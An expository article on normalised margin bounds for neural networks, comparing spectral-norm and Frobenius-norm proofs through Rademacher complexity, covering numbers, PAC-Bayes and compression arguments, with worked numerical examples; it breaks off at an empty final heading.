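# Normalised margin bounds for neural networks: spectral and Frobenius norms, and the Gaussian process prior

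## Margins, weight norms and test error

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Engineers train it by adjusting its parameters until it labels a set of examples correctly, but they want a low error rate on new examples from the same source, called the test error. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the error rate on the training examples. Statistical learning theorists look for upper bounds on this gap that can be computed from the trained classifier and its training data. For neural networks, one family of bounds depends on the size of the weights and on the margin, which is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the highest score among the other classes. Large margins and small weights give a small bound. The bounds differ in how they measure the weights, and the main measures are the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm of each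 layer's weight matrix.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trace this idea to Peter Bartlett's work in the late 1990s, which showed that the magnitude of the weights can matter more than their number in large networks of sigmoid (S-shaped) units.

### Networks and their margins

A feed-forward network of depth L passes an input x through L weight matrices W_1 to W_L. Between one matrix and the next it applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, φ(t) = max(0, t), to every coordinate:

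f(x) = W_L φ(W_(L−1) … φ(W_1 x) …)

The input has d_0 coordinates, and layer l has d_l units, one for each row of W_l. Practical networks also add a constant, the bias, at each unit. Theorists often drop it, as Nagarajan (2021) does for most of his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*.

With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, the network has one output, and the margin is y f(x), which is positive exactly when the output has the right sign. With more classes, the network outputs one score per class, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, f(x)_y − max_{j≠y} f(x)_j. If three classes score 2, 5 and 4.5, the margin is 0.5 when the second class is correct and −0.5 when the third is.

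The size of a raw margin means little by itself. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has a first weight matrix W_1 with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and a second W_2 = (1, −1). The input (1, 0.5) gives (3, 2) in the hidden layer and an output of 3 − 2 = 1, so if the label is +1, the margin is 1. If every weight is doubled, the hidden layer becomes (6, 4), W_2 becomes (2, −2), and the margin becomes 12 − 8 = 4. Doubling the weights multiplies every output by four without changing its sign, so the two networks make the same decision on every input and have the same test error.

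A ReLU network with L layers and no biases is homogeneous, so multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. A bound that shrank whenever the raw margin grew would therefore be false. Nagarajan makes this argument about a bound proportional to 1/γ, where γ is the margin that the network reaches on its training points. Multiplying the last layer by a large number α divides the bound by α, bringing it closer to zero, but doesn't change the test error.

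Raw margins are also a poor guide to test error in practice. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on the ten-class photograph collection CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The two networks had similar distributions of raw margins over the training set, although a network trained on random labels can do no better than guess on new images. The remedy is a normalised margin, which divides the margin by a measure of weight size, and usually of input size too, that grows at the same rate as the margin when the weights grow.

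### Measuring a weight matrix

The spectral norm ‖W‖_2 is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The (2,1) norm, as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky apply it to a layer, is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows, where each row contains the weights coming into one unit. The table compares the matrix W_1 from the example with a matrix B that has the same entries in different places.

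| Matrix | Rows | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | (2,1) norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 | (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 25/16 ≈ 1.56 |
| B | (3, 0) and (4, 0) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

Moving the 4 into the first column doesn't change the size of any entry, so the Frobenius and (2,1) norms stay the same. The spectral norm rises because both units of B respond to the same input coordinate. B sends (1, 0) to (3, 4), which has length 5, whereas W_1 stretches no vector by more than a factor of 4. The stable rank, ‖W‖_F² divided by ‖W‖_2², is therefore lower for B. It equals 1 when the matrix has rank one and never exceeds the ordinary rank.

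Nagarajan notes that in a square layer with H units and standard random initialisation, the Frobenius norm grows like √H while the spectral norm stays roughly constant. If the entries are Gaussian with variance 1/H, the spectral norm settles near 2, so at width 1,000 the stable rank is about 250. On the same network, a bound that uses the product of the layers' Frobenius norms can therefore differ by orders of magnitude from one that uses the product of their spectral norms.

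Dividing the margin by either product solves the doubling problem. In the example, the spectral norms are 4 and √2, so their product is 5.66, and dividing the first input's margin of 1 by it gives 0.177. Doubling the weights raises the margin to 4 and the product to 22.6, so the ratio is still 0.177.

### Uniform bounds, and why counting parameters fails

If we fix a classifier before seeing any data and test it on n independent examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality its true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 1.2 percentage points. The inequality does not cover a trained classifier's error on its own training set, because training chose the classifier to fit those examples.

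A uniform bound gets round this by holding for all classifiers in a class at once, whichever of them training selects. For a class of M classifiers, Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it by adding up the M failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n))

A thousand candidates raise the 1.2 points to 2.2, and a million raise them to 2.9. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, but neural networks offer an enormous number of them. Alquier considers a network with 100 hidden units that reads images of 10,000 pixels and is trained on 10,000 images. In this case 2 to the power 1,000,100 takes the place of M, and the square root comes to about 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58, which does not match its own formula).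 Theorists call a bound of 1 or more vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1.

Infinite classes need a different measure of size, and the classical one is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It does not help here because it is typically larger than the number of training examples. For networks trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy put the best known upper bounds on the VC dimension between 26 million and 187 million. The true value could be lower, but the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters, and on MNIST a first layer of just 72 units already has more weights than there are training images.

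An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives strong evidence that real networks use more than a small part of this capacity. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels in place of the true ones. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each training image, fit the random labels perfectly under the same training settings used for the true labels. It got 9.78% of test images right, which is about chance for ten classes. With true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same network also fit every training image, but it got 85.75% of test images right. Adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, raised this only to 86.03%.

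A bound that depends only on the architecture and on n has the same value for both trained networks. It must be at least as large as the gap of the network trained on random labels, about 90 percentage points, so it is useless for the other network, whose gap is 14 points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that if the class of functions that training can reach were simple, random labels would have led to high training error, which they did not. An explanation needs some quantity that differs between the two trained networks. Weight size is a natural candidate, since the weights tend to be larger after training on random labels.

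### Rademacher complexity and the ramp loss

To bring weight size into a uniform bound, theorists need a measure of a class that responds to the scale of its functions as well as to how many there are. Rademacher complexity is the usual choice. Flip a fair coin for each training point to get signs ε_i = ±1, find the function in the class F that correlates best with the coins, and average over the flips:

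Rad(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i) ]

A class that can match any pattern of signs with outputs of ±1 has a Rademacher complexity of 1, the worst possible value. Zhang and colleagues point out that their experiment closely matches the definition of this complexity, so they expect an unrestricted network class to have a complexity close to 1. Capping the weights shrinks the class and can lower its complexity.

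The margin comes in through the loss. Counting errors gives a function that jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin crosses zero, and a jump is awkward because an arbitrarily small change in output can cause it. The ramp loss at margin γ smooths the jump. It equals 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above γ, and 1 − m/γ for a margin m in between. It is never smaller than the error count, and never larger than the count of points with margin below γ. Its slope is 1/γ, and a contraction lemma due to Talagrand turns that slope into a factor in front of the complexity. In Mohri, *Support Vector Machines*, a set of textbook slides, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

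test error ≤ average ramp loss at γ + (2/γ) Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

A larger γ makes the complexity term cheaper, but more training points then fall short of it and add to the ramp loss.

### The linear case

The relation between margin and weight norm is clearest for a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x. A support vector machine finds the hyperplane that separates the two classes and lies farthest from its nearest training point. If w is scaled so that the nearest point has margin 1, that distance, the normalised margin, is 1/‖w‖, so maximising it means minimising ‖w‖.

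Suppose every input has length at most R and every w in the class has length at most Λ. The proof in Worrell, *Margin Theory*, a set of lecture notes, takes a few lines. For a given set of coin flips, the best w points along the vector v = Σ ε_i x_i and achieves Λ‖v‖. On average ‖v‖² equals Σ‖x_i‖², because the cross terms ε_i ε_j cancel, and that sum is at most nR². Hence the average length of v is at most R√n, and dividing by n gives Rad(F) ≤ ΛR/√n. Putting this into the margin bound yields

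test error ≤ (share of training points with margin below γ) + 2ΛR/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The bound does not depend on the input dimension, which is why support vector machines can work with thousands of features, or infinitely many. For R = Λ = 1 and γ = 0.1, its last two terms sum to about 0.24 at n = 10,000 and 0.024 at n = 1,000,000.

Λ must be fixed before anyone sees the data, but ‖w‖ is known only after training. Worrell therefore uses a sequence of classes that cap ‖w‖ at 2, 4, 8 and so on, and assigns each class a share of the failure probability δ. The bound for the trained w uses the smallest class that contains it, which increases the main term by at most a factor of 2 and adds a small logarithmic term.

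*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) describes a second proof, by Grønlund and colleagues, that shows more clearly why margins help. The proof maps all the points at random into a space of about 1/γ² dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor, and rounds w to a grid there. If the inputs have length at most 1, the mapping and rounding change most margins by less than γ/2, so a classifier with margin γ still classifies most points correctly after rounding. The rounded classifiers form a finite class, so the counting argument applies to them.

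Larsen and Schalburg refine that proof for linear classifiers. When every training point has margin at least γ, their bound scales as 1/(γ²n) times a logarithm, which shrinks much faster than 1/(γ√n) as n grows. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, 1/(γ²n) is 0.01 and 1/(γ√n) is 0.1. A lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues matches theirs up to constant factors, so no guarantee based on the margin alone can be better by more than a constant factor.

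### From one layer to many

Bounds for networks copy the linear one:

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin below γ) + C × (weight size × input size)/(γ√n)

Here C stands for constants and logarithms, and the bound also includes a small term for the failure probability. A linear classifier has a single row of weights, so its spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms all equal ‖w‖ and the choice of norm makes no difference. For a matrix with many rows these norms can differ, and the differences compound with depth. Bartlett and colleagues measure weight size by the spectral complexity, a product of spectral norms with a correction factor. Other work normalises by Frobenius norms adjusted for width, which gives the scaled Frobenius margin. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still bounds the generalisation gap by weight complexity relative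 to the margin.

Rademacher complexity is one way to prove such a bound. A PAC-Bayes bound is another, and it concerns a distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. Fix a prior P over weights before seeing the data. Training may then produce any distribution Q, and the price depends on how far Q has moved from P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero when the two agree. One version by David McAllester, which Alquier reproduces, has with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

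average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8)/(2n − 1))

Margins are used to extend the bound to a single network. Let Q be the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise of scale σ, and let P be a Gaussian of the same scale centred at zero. The divergence is then ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the layers. Nagarajan states a result of Neyshabur and colleagues under which the bound carries over to the network without noise, provided that the noise usually changes no output by more than γ/4. A network with larger margins can tolerate more noise, and a larger σ makes the divergence smaller, so the bound again depends on the ratio of weight size to margin.

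Dziugaite and Roy evaluated the best norm-based Rademacher bounds of the time on ordinarily trained networks and found them vacuous. They got tighter bounds by searching for a distribution Q around the trained weights that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound, with the prior centred on the random starting weights. On a two-class version of MNIST, this gave bounds between 16% and 22% for networks whose test error, with the noise included, was about 3%. On random labels, the same procedure gave a vacuous bound of 1.35. Alquier reports that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reached a bound of 2.79% on MNIST, against a test error of about 2%, by using part of the data to choose the prior. These bounds apply to networks with random noise in their weights and come from numerical optimisation, so they do not show that a ratio of norm to margin explains test error.

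A vacuous bound can still indicate which networks generalise better. Nagarajan suggests judging an explanatory bound by whether it changes in parallel with the real generalisation gap as the label noise, width or number of training examples varies. The constant C hardly matters for this test, but the choice of norm does, because different norms can grow at very different rates with width or training set size.

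## Proofs that use spectral norms

Most later work on spectral norms starts from a theorem by Bartlett and colleagues. Take a network with weight matrices W_1 to W_L and, before looking at the data, choose a reference matrix M_l of the same shape as each W_l. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training points, every setting of the weights and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

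test error ≤ (share of training points with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖_F S ln D / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

X is the table whose n rows are the training inputs, so ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖_F/n equals B/√n, the same rate as in the linear case. D is the largest of the widths d_0 to d_L, and Õ hides constants and further logarithms. S is the spectral complexity:

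S = (‖W_1‖_2 × … × ‖W_L‖_2) × ( Σ_l (‖W_l − M_l‖_(2,1) / ‖W_l‖_2)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The bound holds because each layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm and ReLU never increases them. The theorem also allows other activation functions that send zero to zero, provided their Lipschitz constants are included in the product.

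The second bracket is a correction factor. If we move the product inside the sum, layer l contributes the product of all the other layers' spectral norms times its own distance ‖W_l − M_l‖_(2,1) from the reference matrix. With a single row of weights w and a zero reference matrix, S is ‖w‖, as in the linear bound. For the two-layer example of the previous section, with W_1 having rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) and W_2 = (1, −1), the ratios in the sum are 7/4 and 1, so the correction factor is 3.84 and S = 5.66 × 3.84 = 21.7. Moving the 4 into the first column of W_1 raises the product of spectral norms by 25% but lowers the first ratio to 7/5, so S rises by only 10%.

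A reference matrix makes the bound depend on how far a layer has moved from a sensible starting point. Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero matrices for AlexNet and identity matrices for ResNet, an architecture whose layers add a correction to a copy of their input. The random initial weights can also serve as references, since they don't depend on the data. A small drawback of a non-zero reference is that the margin divided by S is no longer exactly unchanged by rescaling, because doubling all the weights doubles W_l but not M_l.

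### From margins to covers

The proof starts from the ramp-loss bound of the previous section but measures the complexity of the loss as a whole. The complexity term becomes 2 Rad(F_γ), where F_γ is the class of functions that map a labelled example to its ramp loss.

Earlier proofs for k classes mostly bounded the complexity of each output score separately, which introduced a factor of √k. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this factor by working with the whole vector of scores. If the score vector moves by a distance e, each score changes by at most e, the margin by at most 2e and the ramp loss by at most 2e/γ, for any number of classes. The proof therefore only needs to approximate the table of scores that a network produces on the n training inputs.

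A cover at resolution η is a finite list of tables such that every network in the class produces a table within Frobenius distance η of one on the list. The covering number is the size of the smallest cover, and its logarithm takes the place of ln M in the bound for a finite class of M classifiers.

### Covering one layer

Suppose a layer has weights W, and let Z be the table of its inputs, with one row per training example and one column per input coordinate. For now, the reference matrix is zero. Each column of the output table holds one unit's outputs and is a weighted sum of the columns of Z.

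Maurey's sparsification lemma, a result from functional analysis, replaces this sum by a short one. Define an atom as a table that is zero except in one unit's column, where it holds plus or minus one column of Z, rescaled to length 1. A layer with d_in inputs and d_out units has 2 d_in d_out atoms. The output table is a combination of atoms with non-negative coefficients, and the coefficients add up to

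T = Σ_j Σ_i |W_ji| ‖z_i‖

where z_i is the i-th column of Z. Now draw k atoms at random, with probabilities in proportion to their coefficients, average them and multiply by T. The expected result is the true output table, and the expected squared error is at most T²/k. Some particular draw must do at least as well as the average, so k = T²/η² atoms (rounded up) are enough to come within η. The list of all possible draws has at most (2 d_in d_out)^k entries, which gives

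ln(covering number) ≤ (T²/η²) ln(2 d_in d_out), up to the rounding of k

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the coefficients for unit j sum to at most the Euclidean norm of its row of weights times ‖Z‖_F. Summing over the units gives T ≤ ‖W‖_(2,1) ‖Z‖_F, which is where the (2,1) norm comes from. Applying the inequality to all the weights at once would instead give the bound √d_out ‖W‖_F ‖Z‖_F, which depends explicitly on the width.

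In the bound above, the width appears only in the number of atoms, inside the logarithm. If T/η = 10, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a log covering number of at most 1,451. Increasing both dimensions to 10,000 multiplies the number of parameters by 100 and raises the bound to 1,911. The argument changes little if the reference matrix M_l is non-zero. The table that M_l produces from a given Z is known, so the proof covers the outputs of W_l − M_l and adds that table to every table on the list.

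### Carrying the cover through the layers

The next step is an induction. Cover the outputs of the first layer, apply ReLU to each table on the list, cover what the second layer can do to each of the resulting tables, and so on. Suppose that the approximate table after layer l − 1 is off by e_(l−1). Multiplying by W_l stretches this error by at most ‖W_l‖_2, and picking the nearest table on the list for layer l adds at most its resolution η_l. So

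e_l ≤ ‖W_l‖_2 e_(l−1) + η_l

and the final error is at most the sum over layers of η_l times the spectral norms of all the layers after l. To keep the final error within η, give layer l a share α_l of it, with the shares adding up to 1, and set η_l to α_l η divided by the product of the later spectral norms.

The earlier layers also matter, because they can lengthen the inputs to layer l by up to the product of their spectral norms, and the log covering number grows with ‖Z‖_F². In a five-layer network whose spectral norms are all 2, the first layer needs a resolution 16 times finer than the last for an equal share of the error, and the last layer may have inputs 16 times as long as the first layer's. Each effect multiplies the layer's log covering number by 16² = 256. In general, the log covering number for layer l is multiplied by the product of the squared spectral norms of all the other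 layers.

Each choice in one layer combines with each choice in the next, so the lengths of the lists multiply and their logarithms add. Writing c_l for the ratio ‖W_l − M_l‖_(2,1)/‖W_l‖_2, the total is

ln(covering number) ≤ (‖X‖_F² ln(2D²)/η²) × (product of squared spectral norms) × Σ_l c_l²/α_l²

The exponents in S come from choosing the shares α_l, which sum to 1, to minimise Σ c_l²/α_l². The best α_l is proportional to c_l^(2/3), and the minimum is (Σ c_l^(2/3))³. The Rademacher bound uses the square root of the log covering number, which changes the outer exponent from 3 to 3/2. For two layers with ratios 500 and 1, the correction factor is 1,000 with equal shares and 512 with the best shares.

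Depth is not an explicit factor in the bound, but it still enters through the sum and the product. If all L ratios equal c, the correction factor is L^(3/2) c. Width can also enter through the ratios. For example, the random Gaussian layer of width 1,000 from the previous section has a spectral norm of about 2. Each row has length about 1, so the (2,1) norm is about 1,000 and the ratio is 500. With zero reference matrices, five such layers have a correction factor of about 5,600. The bound can be small for wide networks only if most rows of W_l − M_l are short, for instance because training has changed few of them.

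### The entropy integral

A cover at one resolution would give a poor bound on Rademacher complexity. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool, uses a chain of covers instead, each twice as fine as the one before, and charges each link its resolution times the square root of its log covering number. In the variant that Bartlett and colleagues prove,

Rad(F_γ) ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) ∫ from α to √n of √(ln(covering number at η)) dη

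for any α > 0. The square root has the form K/η here, with K = (2/γ) ‖X‖_F √(ln(2D²)) S, so every link costs about the same and the integral is K ln(√n/α). Taking α = 1/n leaves a bound of order K ln(n)/n, which is the margin term of the theorem.

This argument assumes caps on the norms that someone fixed in advance, so Bartlett and colleagues divide all possible norms and margins into a grid and give each cell part of the failure probability, much as Worrell does for linear classifiers. The margin term that results is roughly

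144 ln(n) ln(2D) ‖X‖_F S/(γn)

These constants are large enough to make the bound vacuous on ordinary data sets. With 50,000 inputs of equal length and D = 1,000, the factor 144 ln(n) ln(2D) is about 11,800, while √n is about 224. With zero reference matrices, S is at least the product of spectral norms, and no margin can exceed √2 times that product times the input length. The margin term is therefore at least 37 for any γ that a training point can reach, even for a single layer. Bartlett and colleagues use S to normalise the margins of trained networks such as AlexNet and compare the distributions, rather than using the theorem to certify an error rate.

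### The lower bound

How much of S could a better proof remove? Bartlett and colleagues answer for the product of spectral norms. Take ReLU networks with one output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and a product of spectral norms of at most r. The Rademacher complexity of this class on the training inputs is at least a constant times r‖X‖_F/n. (The printed theorem omits the 1/n that the paper's own definition of the complexity includes.)

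The proof builds a network that computes a linear function a·x. Its first layer has two units that compute a·x and −a·x, and after ReLU one holds |a·x| and the other holds zero. The middle layers copy the two values, and the last layer subtracts one from the other to recover a·x. The first and last layers have spectral norms √2‖a‖ and √2, and the middle layers have norm 1, so the product is 2‖a‖. The class therefore contains every linear function with ‖a‖ ≤ r/2, and these functions alone have a complexity of order r‖X‖_F/n.

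The lower bound does not include the correction factor. This factor is about 19 for a five-layer network built in this way and in the thousands for the wide random network above, so the upper and lower bounds can be far apart. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether other norms would give a smaller correction on practical networks, and whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constant. They add that a stronger lower bound might rule out either improvement.

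### Why few inputs attain the product

A network stretches an input by the full product of its layers' spectral norms only if the input to each layer lies along the direction that layer stretches most and ReLU removes nothing. Suppose that one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Ten such alternating layers have a product of spectral norms of 2^10 = 1,024, yet the network returns every non-negative input unchanged.

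Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, put the spectral norms of practical weight matrices at 2 or 3, so their product over L layers grows at least like 2^L. They argue that, for most inputs, the layers do not all stretch the signal by their full spectral norms.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, tested this on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, with a norm 10% of that input's, and tracked its effect through the later layers. The relative effect shrank quickly from layer to layer. They explain that a real input tends to lie along the directions a matrix stretches most, while noise spreads over all directions, most of which have small singular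 values. Even without its logarithmic and depth factors, the spectral bound for this network came to about 10^15.

The lower bound applies to a class defined by weight norms alone, which includes networks that are highly sensitive on the training inputs. It therefore does not rule out a tighter bound that also depends on the sensitivity measured on those inputs. Such a bound can be larger for the highly sensitive networks and smaller for the others.

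### Sensitivity measured on the data

Arora and colleagues measure sensitivity by how much signal each layer lets through. The cushion of layer l is the largest number μ_l such that, for every training example, the output of W_l is at least μ_l ‖W_l‖_F times as long as its input. A large cushion means that the layer passes the signal well compared with noise. A second cushion, μ_(l→), does the same for the Jacobians from layer l to the layers above it. (A Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives, which describes how a small change in one layer's output affects a later one.)

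They then compress the network. For each weight matrix they keep only its inner products with a few random matrices of ±1 entries, drawn before seeing the data, and rebuild an approximate matrix from these numbers. The rebuilding error behaves like Gaussian noise and dies out on its way up, so a network with large cushions needs few numbers. Counting them gives, for the compressed network,

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin at most γ) + Õ( √( c² L² max ‖f(x)‖² Σ_l 1/(μ_l² μ_(l→)²) / (γ²n) ) )

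Here max ‖f(x)‖ is the length of the longest score vector on the training set, and c is the largest factor by which ReLU shortens any layer's vector. The theorem also requires the network to behave almost linearly under the compression noise.

This bound avoids the product of spectral norms, but it applies to the compressed network, not the trained one. Arora and colleagues could verify the cushions only on the training set, and leave showing that they hold on other data to future work. The bound is also still too large. Ignoring constants, logarithms and depth, it gives layer 12 of VGG-19 about 23,000 effective parameters, compared with 2.4 million actual ones, but it gives layer 6 about 3.5 million, compared with 590,000. The seven layers they list have more than 4 million effective parameters in total, while the training set has 50,000 images.

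Nagarajan and Kolter address the gap between the compressed and the original network. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers the noiseless network only if the network tolerates noise in its weights on both training and test inputs. This tolerance can be checked on the training inputs, but the bound cannot depend on the test inputs, so they extend the guarantee to test inputs one layer at a time. If the outputs and Jacobians of the first layers are not too large on most test inputs, noise barely disturbs the next layer on those inputs. A PAC-Bayes bound can then extend the same limits on that layer's outputs and Jacobians from training to test inputs. The last step does the same for the margin. Each step adds its own PAC-Bayes term, so the total grows linearly with the number of conditions.

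In his thesis, Nagarajan explains a further improvement to the bound. Earlier proofs of this kind needed at least half of the noise draws to be harmless on every possible input at once. His version fixes an input first and requires all but a fraction 1/√n of the draws to be harmless on that input. The stricter fraction adds only a logarithmic factor, and noise does much less damage to a fixed input than to the worst one.

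The resulting bound holds for the original ReLU network and contains no product of spectral norms. The proof requires that noise not change the sign of any pre-activation, the value that enters a ReLU, so the bound scales with the inverse of the smallest absolute pre-activation on the training data. In practice a few pre-activations are arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the bound large. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this to the conditions they chose for ReLU networks, not to their general method.

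Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, return to covering numbers. They observe that the proof by Bartlett and colleagues needs each layer's output to have bounded length and the rest of the network to be Lipschitz in that output. Both conditions must hold for every network in the class, which puts the product of spectral norms into the bound. Wei and Ma instead replace the ramp loss with one that equals it wherever the hidden layers and Jacobians are no larger than their maximum on the training set, and rises to 1 where they are much larger. The new loss is never below the ramp loss and agrees with it on the training data, so a bound on the new loss is also a bound on the ramp loss.

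Limiting only the Jacobians of the output does not work, because these limits depend on the hidden layers and may themselves change abruptly. Wei and Ma limit the Jacobians between every pair of layers, and then the new loss has a Lipschitz constant that is polynomial in the measured quantities. In a simplified version of their result, let t be the longest hidden vector or input on the training set and J the largest spectral norm of any Jacobian between layers, both at least 1. If the network classifies every training point with margin at least γ, its test error is at most, up to logarithms and a term for the failure probability,

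[ (J/γ + L³J²) t (1 + Σ_l ‖W_l‖_(2,1)^(2/3))^(3/2) + L²J (1 + Σ_l ‖W_l‖_(1,1)^(2/3))^(3/2) ] / √n

The (1,1) norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and it appears because the proof must also cover the Jacobians. It can be much larger than the (2,1) norm when the weights are dense. Only the J/γ term shrinks as the margin grows, so a very large margin cannot make this bound small. The activation function must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU. Wei and Ma sketch a ReLU version, but it again depends on the inverse pre-activations.

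They also penalised the Jacobian of the margin directly while training a 16-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. Without data augmentation, test error fell from 10.44% to 8.25%, and with a low learning rate it fell from 5.98% to 5.46%. Sensitivity on the data therefore seems to matter for test error, although the experiment does not show whether the bound itself ranks networks correctly.

All these bounds use one normaliser for the whole training set, and it is often a product of several maxima that different examples attain. The follow-up *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2019) changes the definition of the margin. It perturbs all layers at once, adding to the output of each layer l a vector u_l times the length of that layer's input. The all-layer margin m(x, y) is the smallest value of √(Σ_l ‖u_l‖²) that makes the network misclassify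 x. For a two-class linear classifier and inputs of length 1, it is the ordinary margin, w·x times the label, or zero if the classifier is wrong.

The benefit shows when one compares two networks. If their l-th layers differ by at most η_l in spectral norm, their all-layer margins on any example differ by at most √(Σ η_l²). To see why, take the smallest perturbation that fools the first network and add to each u_l whatever makes up for the difference between the two layers. The second network then computes exactly the same wrong answer. No later layer amplifies the error, because the perturbations absorb it where it arises. The complexities of the layers add up instead of multiplying, and every network that fits its training data satisfies

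test error ≲ ((Σ_l C_l)/√n) × √(average of 1/m(x, y)² over the training set) × log² n

plus a term of order 1/n up to logarithms. C_l measures the complexity of layer l and grows with its weight norms. Each training example now has its own normaliser, so a few awkward examples count only through their share of the average.

This bound applies to ReLU networks and does not involve inverse pre-activations, but the all-layer margin is hard to compute. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma derive a lower bound on this margin from the ordinary margin, the hidden-layer lengths and the Jacobians at the same example. The computable version of the generalisation bound therefore again requires smooth activations, as well as zero training error.

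Wei and Ma also trained image classifiers to resist small perturbations in all layers at once. On CIFAR-10 the error of a 28-layer network fell from 3.82% to 3.00%, and from 8.17% to 6.01% when 20% of the labels were random. These figures are the best validation error reached during a single run of each method, so part of the smaller gain could be due to chance. The error fell for both network sizes in every setting they reported on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100.

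## Proofs that use Frobenius norms, and how the two compare

Another family of proofs measures every layer by its Frobenius norm. The resulting bounds contain no correction factor and no explicit width. However, they multiply Frobenius norms where the spectral complexity S multiplies spectral norms, and a matrix's Frobenius norm is never the smaller of the two. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this kind. Write Π_F for the product ‖W_1‖_F × … × ‖W_L‖_F and Π_2 for the product of the spectral norms, and let every input have length at most B. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, restate the result for networks with one output as

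Rad(F) ≤ C 2^L Π_F B/√n

Here F is the set of networks whose Frobenius norms have a product of at most Π_F, and C is a constant. The margin bound divides this by γ. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) accordingly lists 4^L Π_F²/γ², the square of 2^L Π_F/γ, as the capacity of a network.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

The proof reduces a network of depth L to one of depth L − 1, then repeats the step until only the inputs are left. Let a_l be an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of layer l. For fixed random signs ε_i, the last layer is a single row of weights that multiplies the vector v = Σ ε_i φ(h(x_i)), where h(x) holds the values that enter the last ReLU. As in the linear case, the row that maximises this product points along v, so the maximum is a_L times the length of v.

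Now look at the layer below, whose rows are w_1, w_2 and so on, and call its input f(x). Since ReLU is homogeneous, the length of each row can move outside it:

‖v‖² = Σ_j ‖w_j‖² ( Σ_i ε_i φ(u_j · f(x_i)) )²

where u_j is the unit vector along w_j. The Frobenius cap limits the sum of the ‖w_j‖², so the total is largest when a single unit gets the whole budget. A layer with a thousand units therefore contributes no more than a layer with one, which is why width does not appear in the bound.

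This leaves the absolute value of one sum over the training points. Bounding the sum and its negative separately introduces a factor of 2, since both have the same average over coin flips. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a_(L−1) times the length of Σ ε_i f(x_i). Removing one layer therefore multiplies the bound by 2a_(L−1). At the input, the average length of Σ ε_i x_i is at most B√n, as for a linear classifier.

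There are L − 1 ReLUs, so the factor is strictly 2^(L−1). At L = 20 this is about 500,000, even if every layer has Frobenius norm 1. Golowich and colleagues note that the 2 in each step is generally unavoidable.

Networks with one unit in each layer give a reason to think that the bound of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro should be smaller. If the weights after the first layer are positive, such a network computes φ(w·x), where the length of w is the product of the layers' norms. The complexity of this class is at most ΛB/√n if that product is at most Λ. Each added layer doubles the bound but does not change the functions in the class.

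### Moving the peeling inside a logarithm

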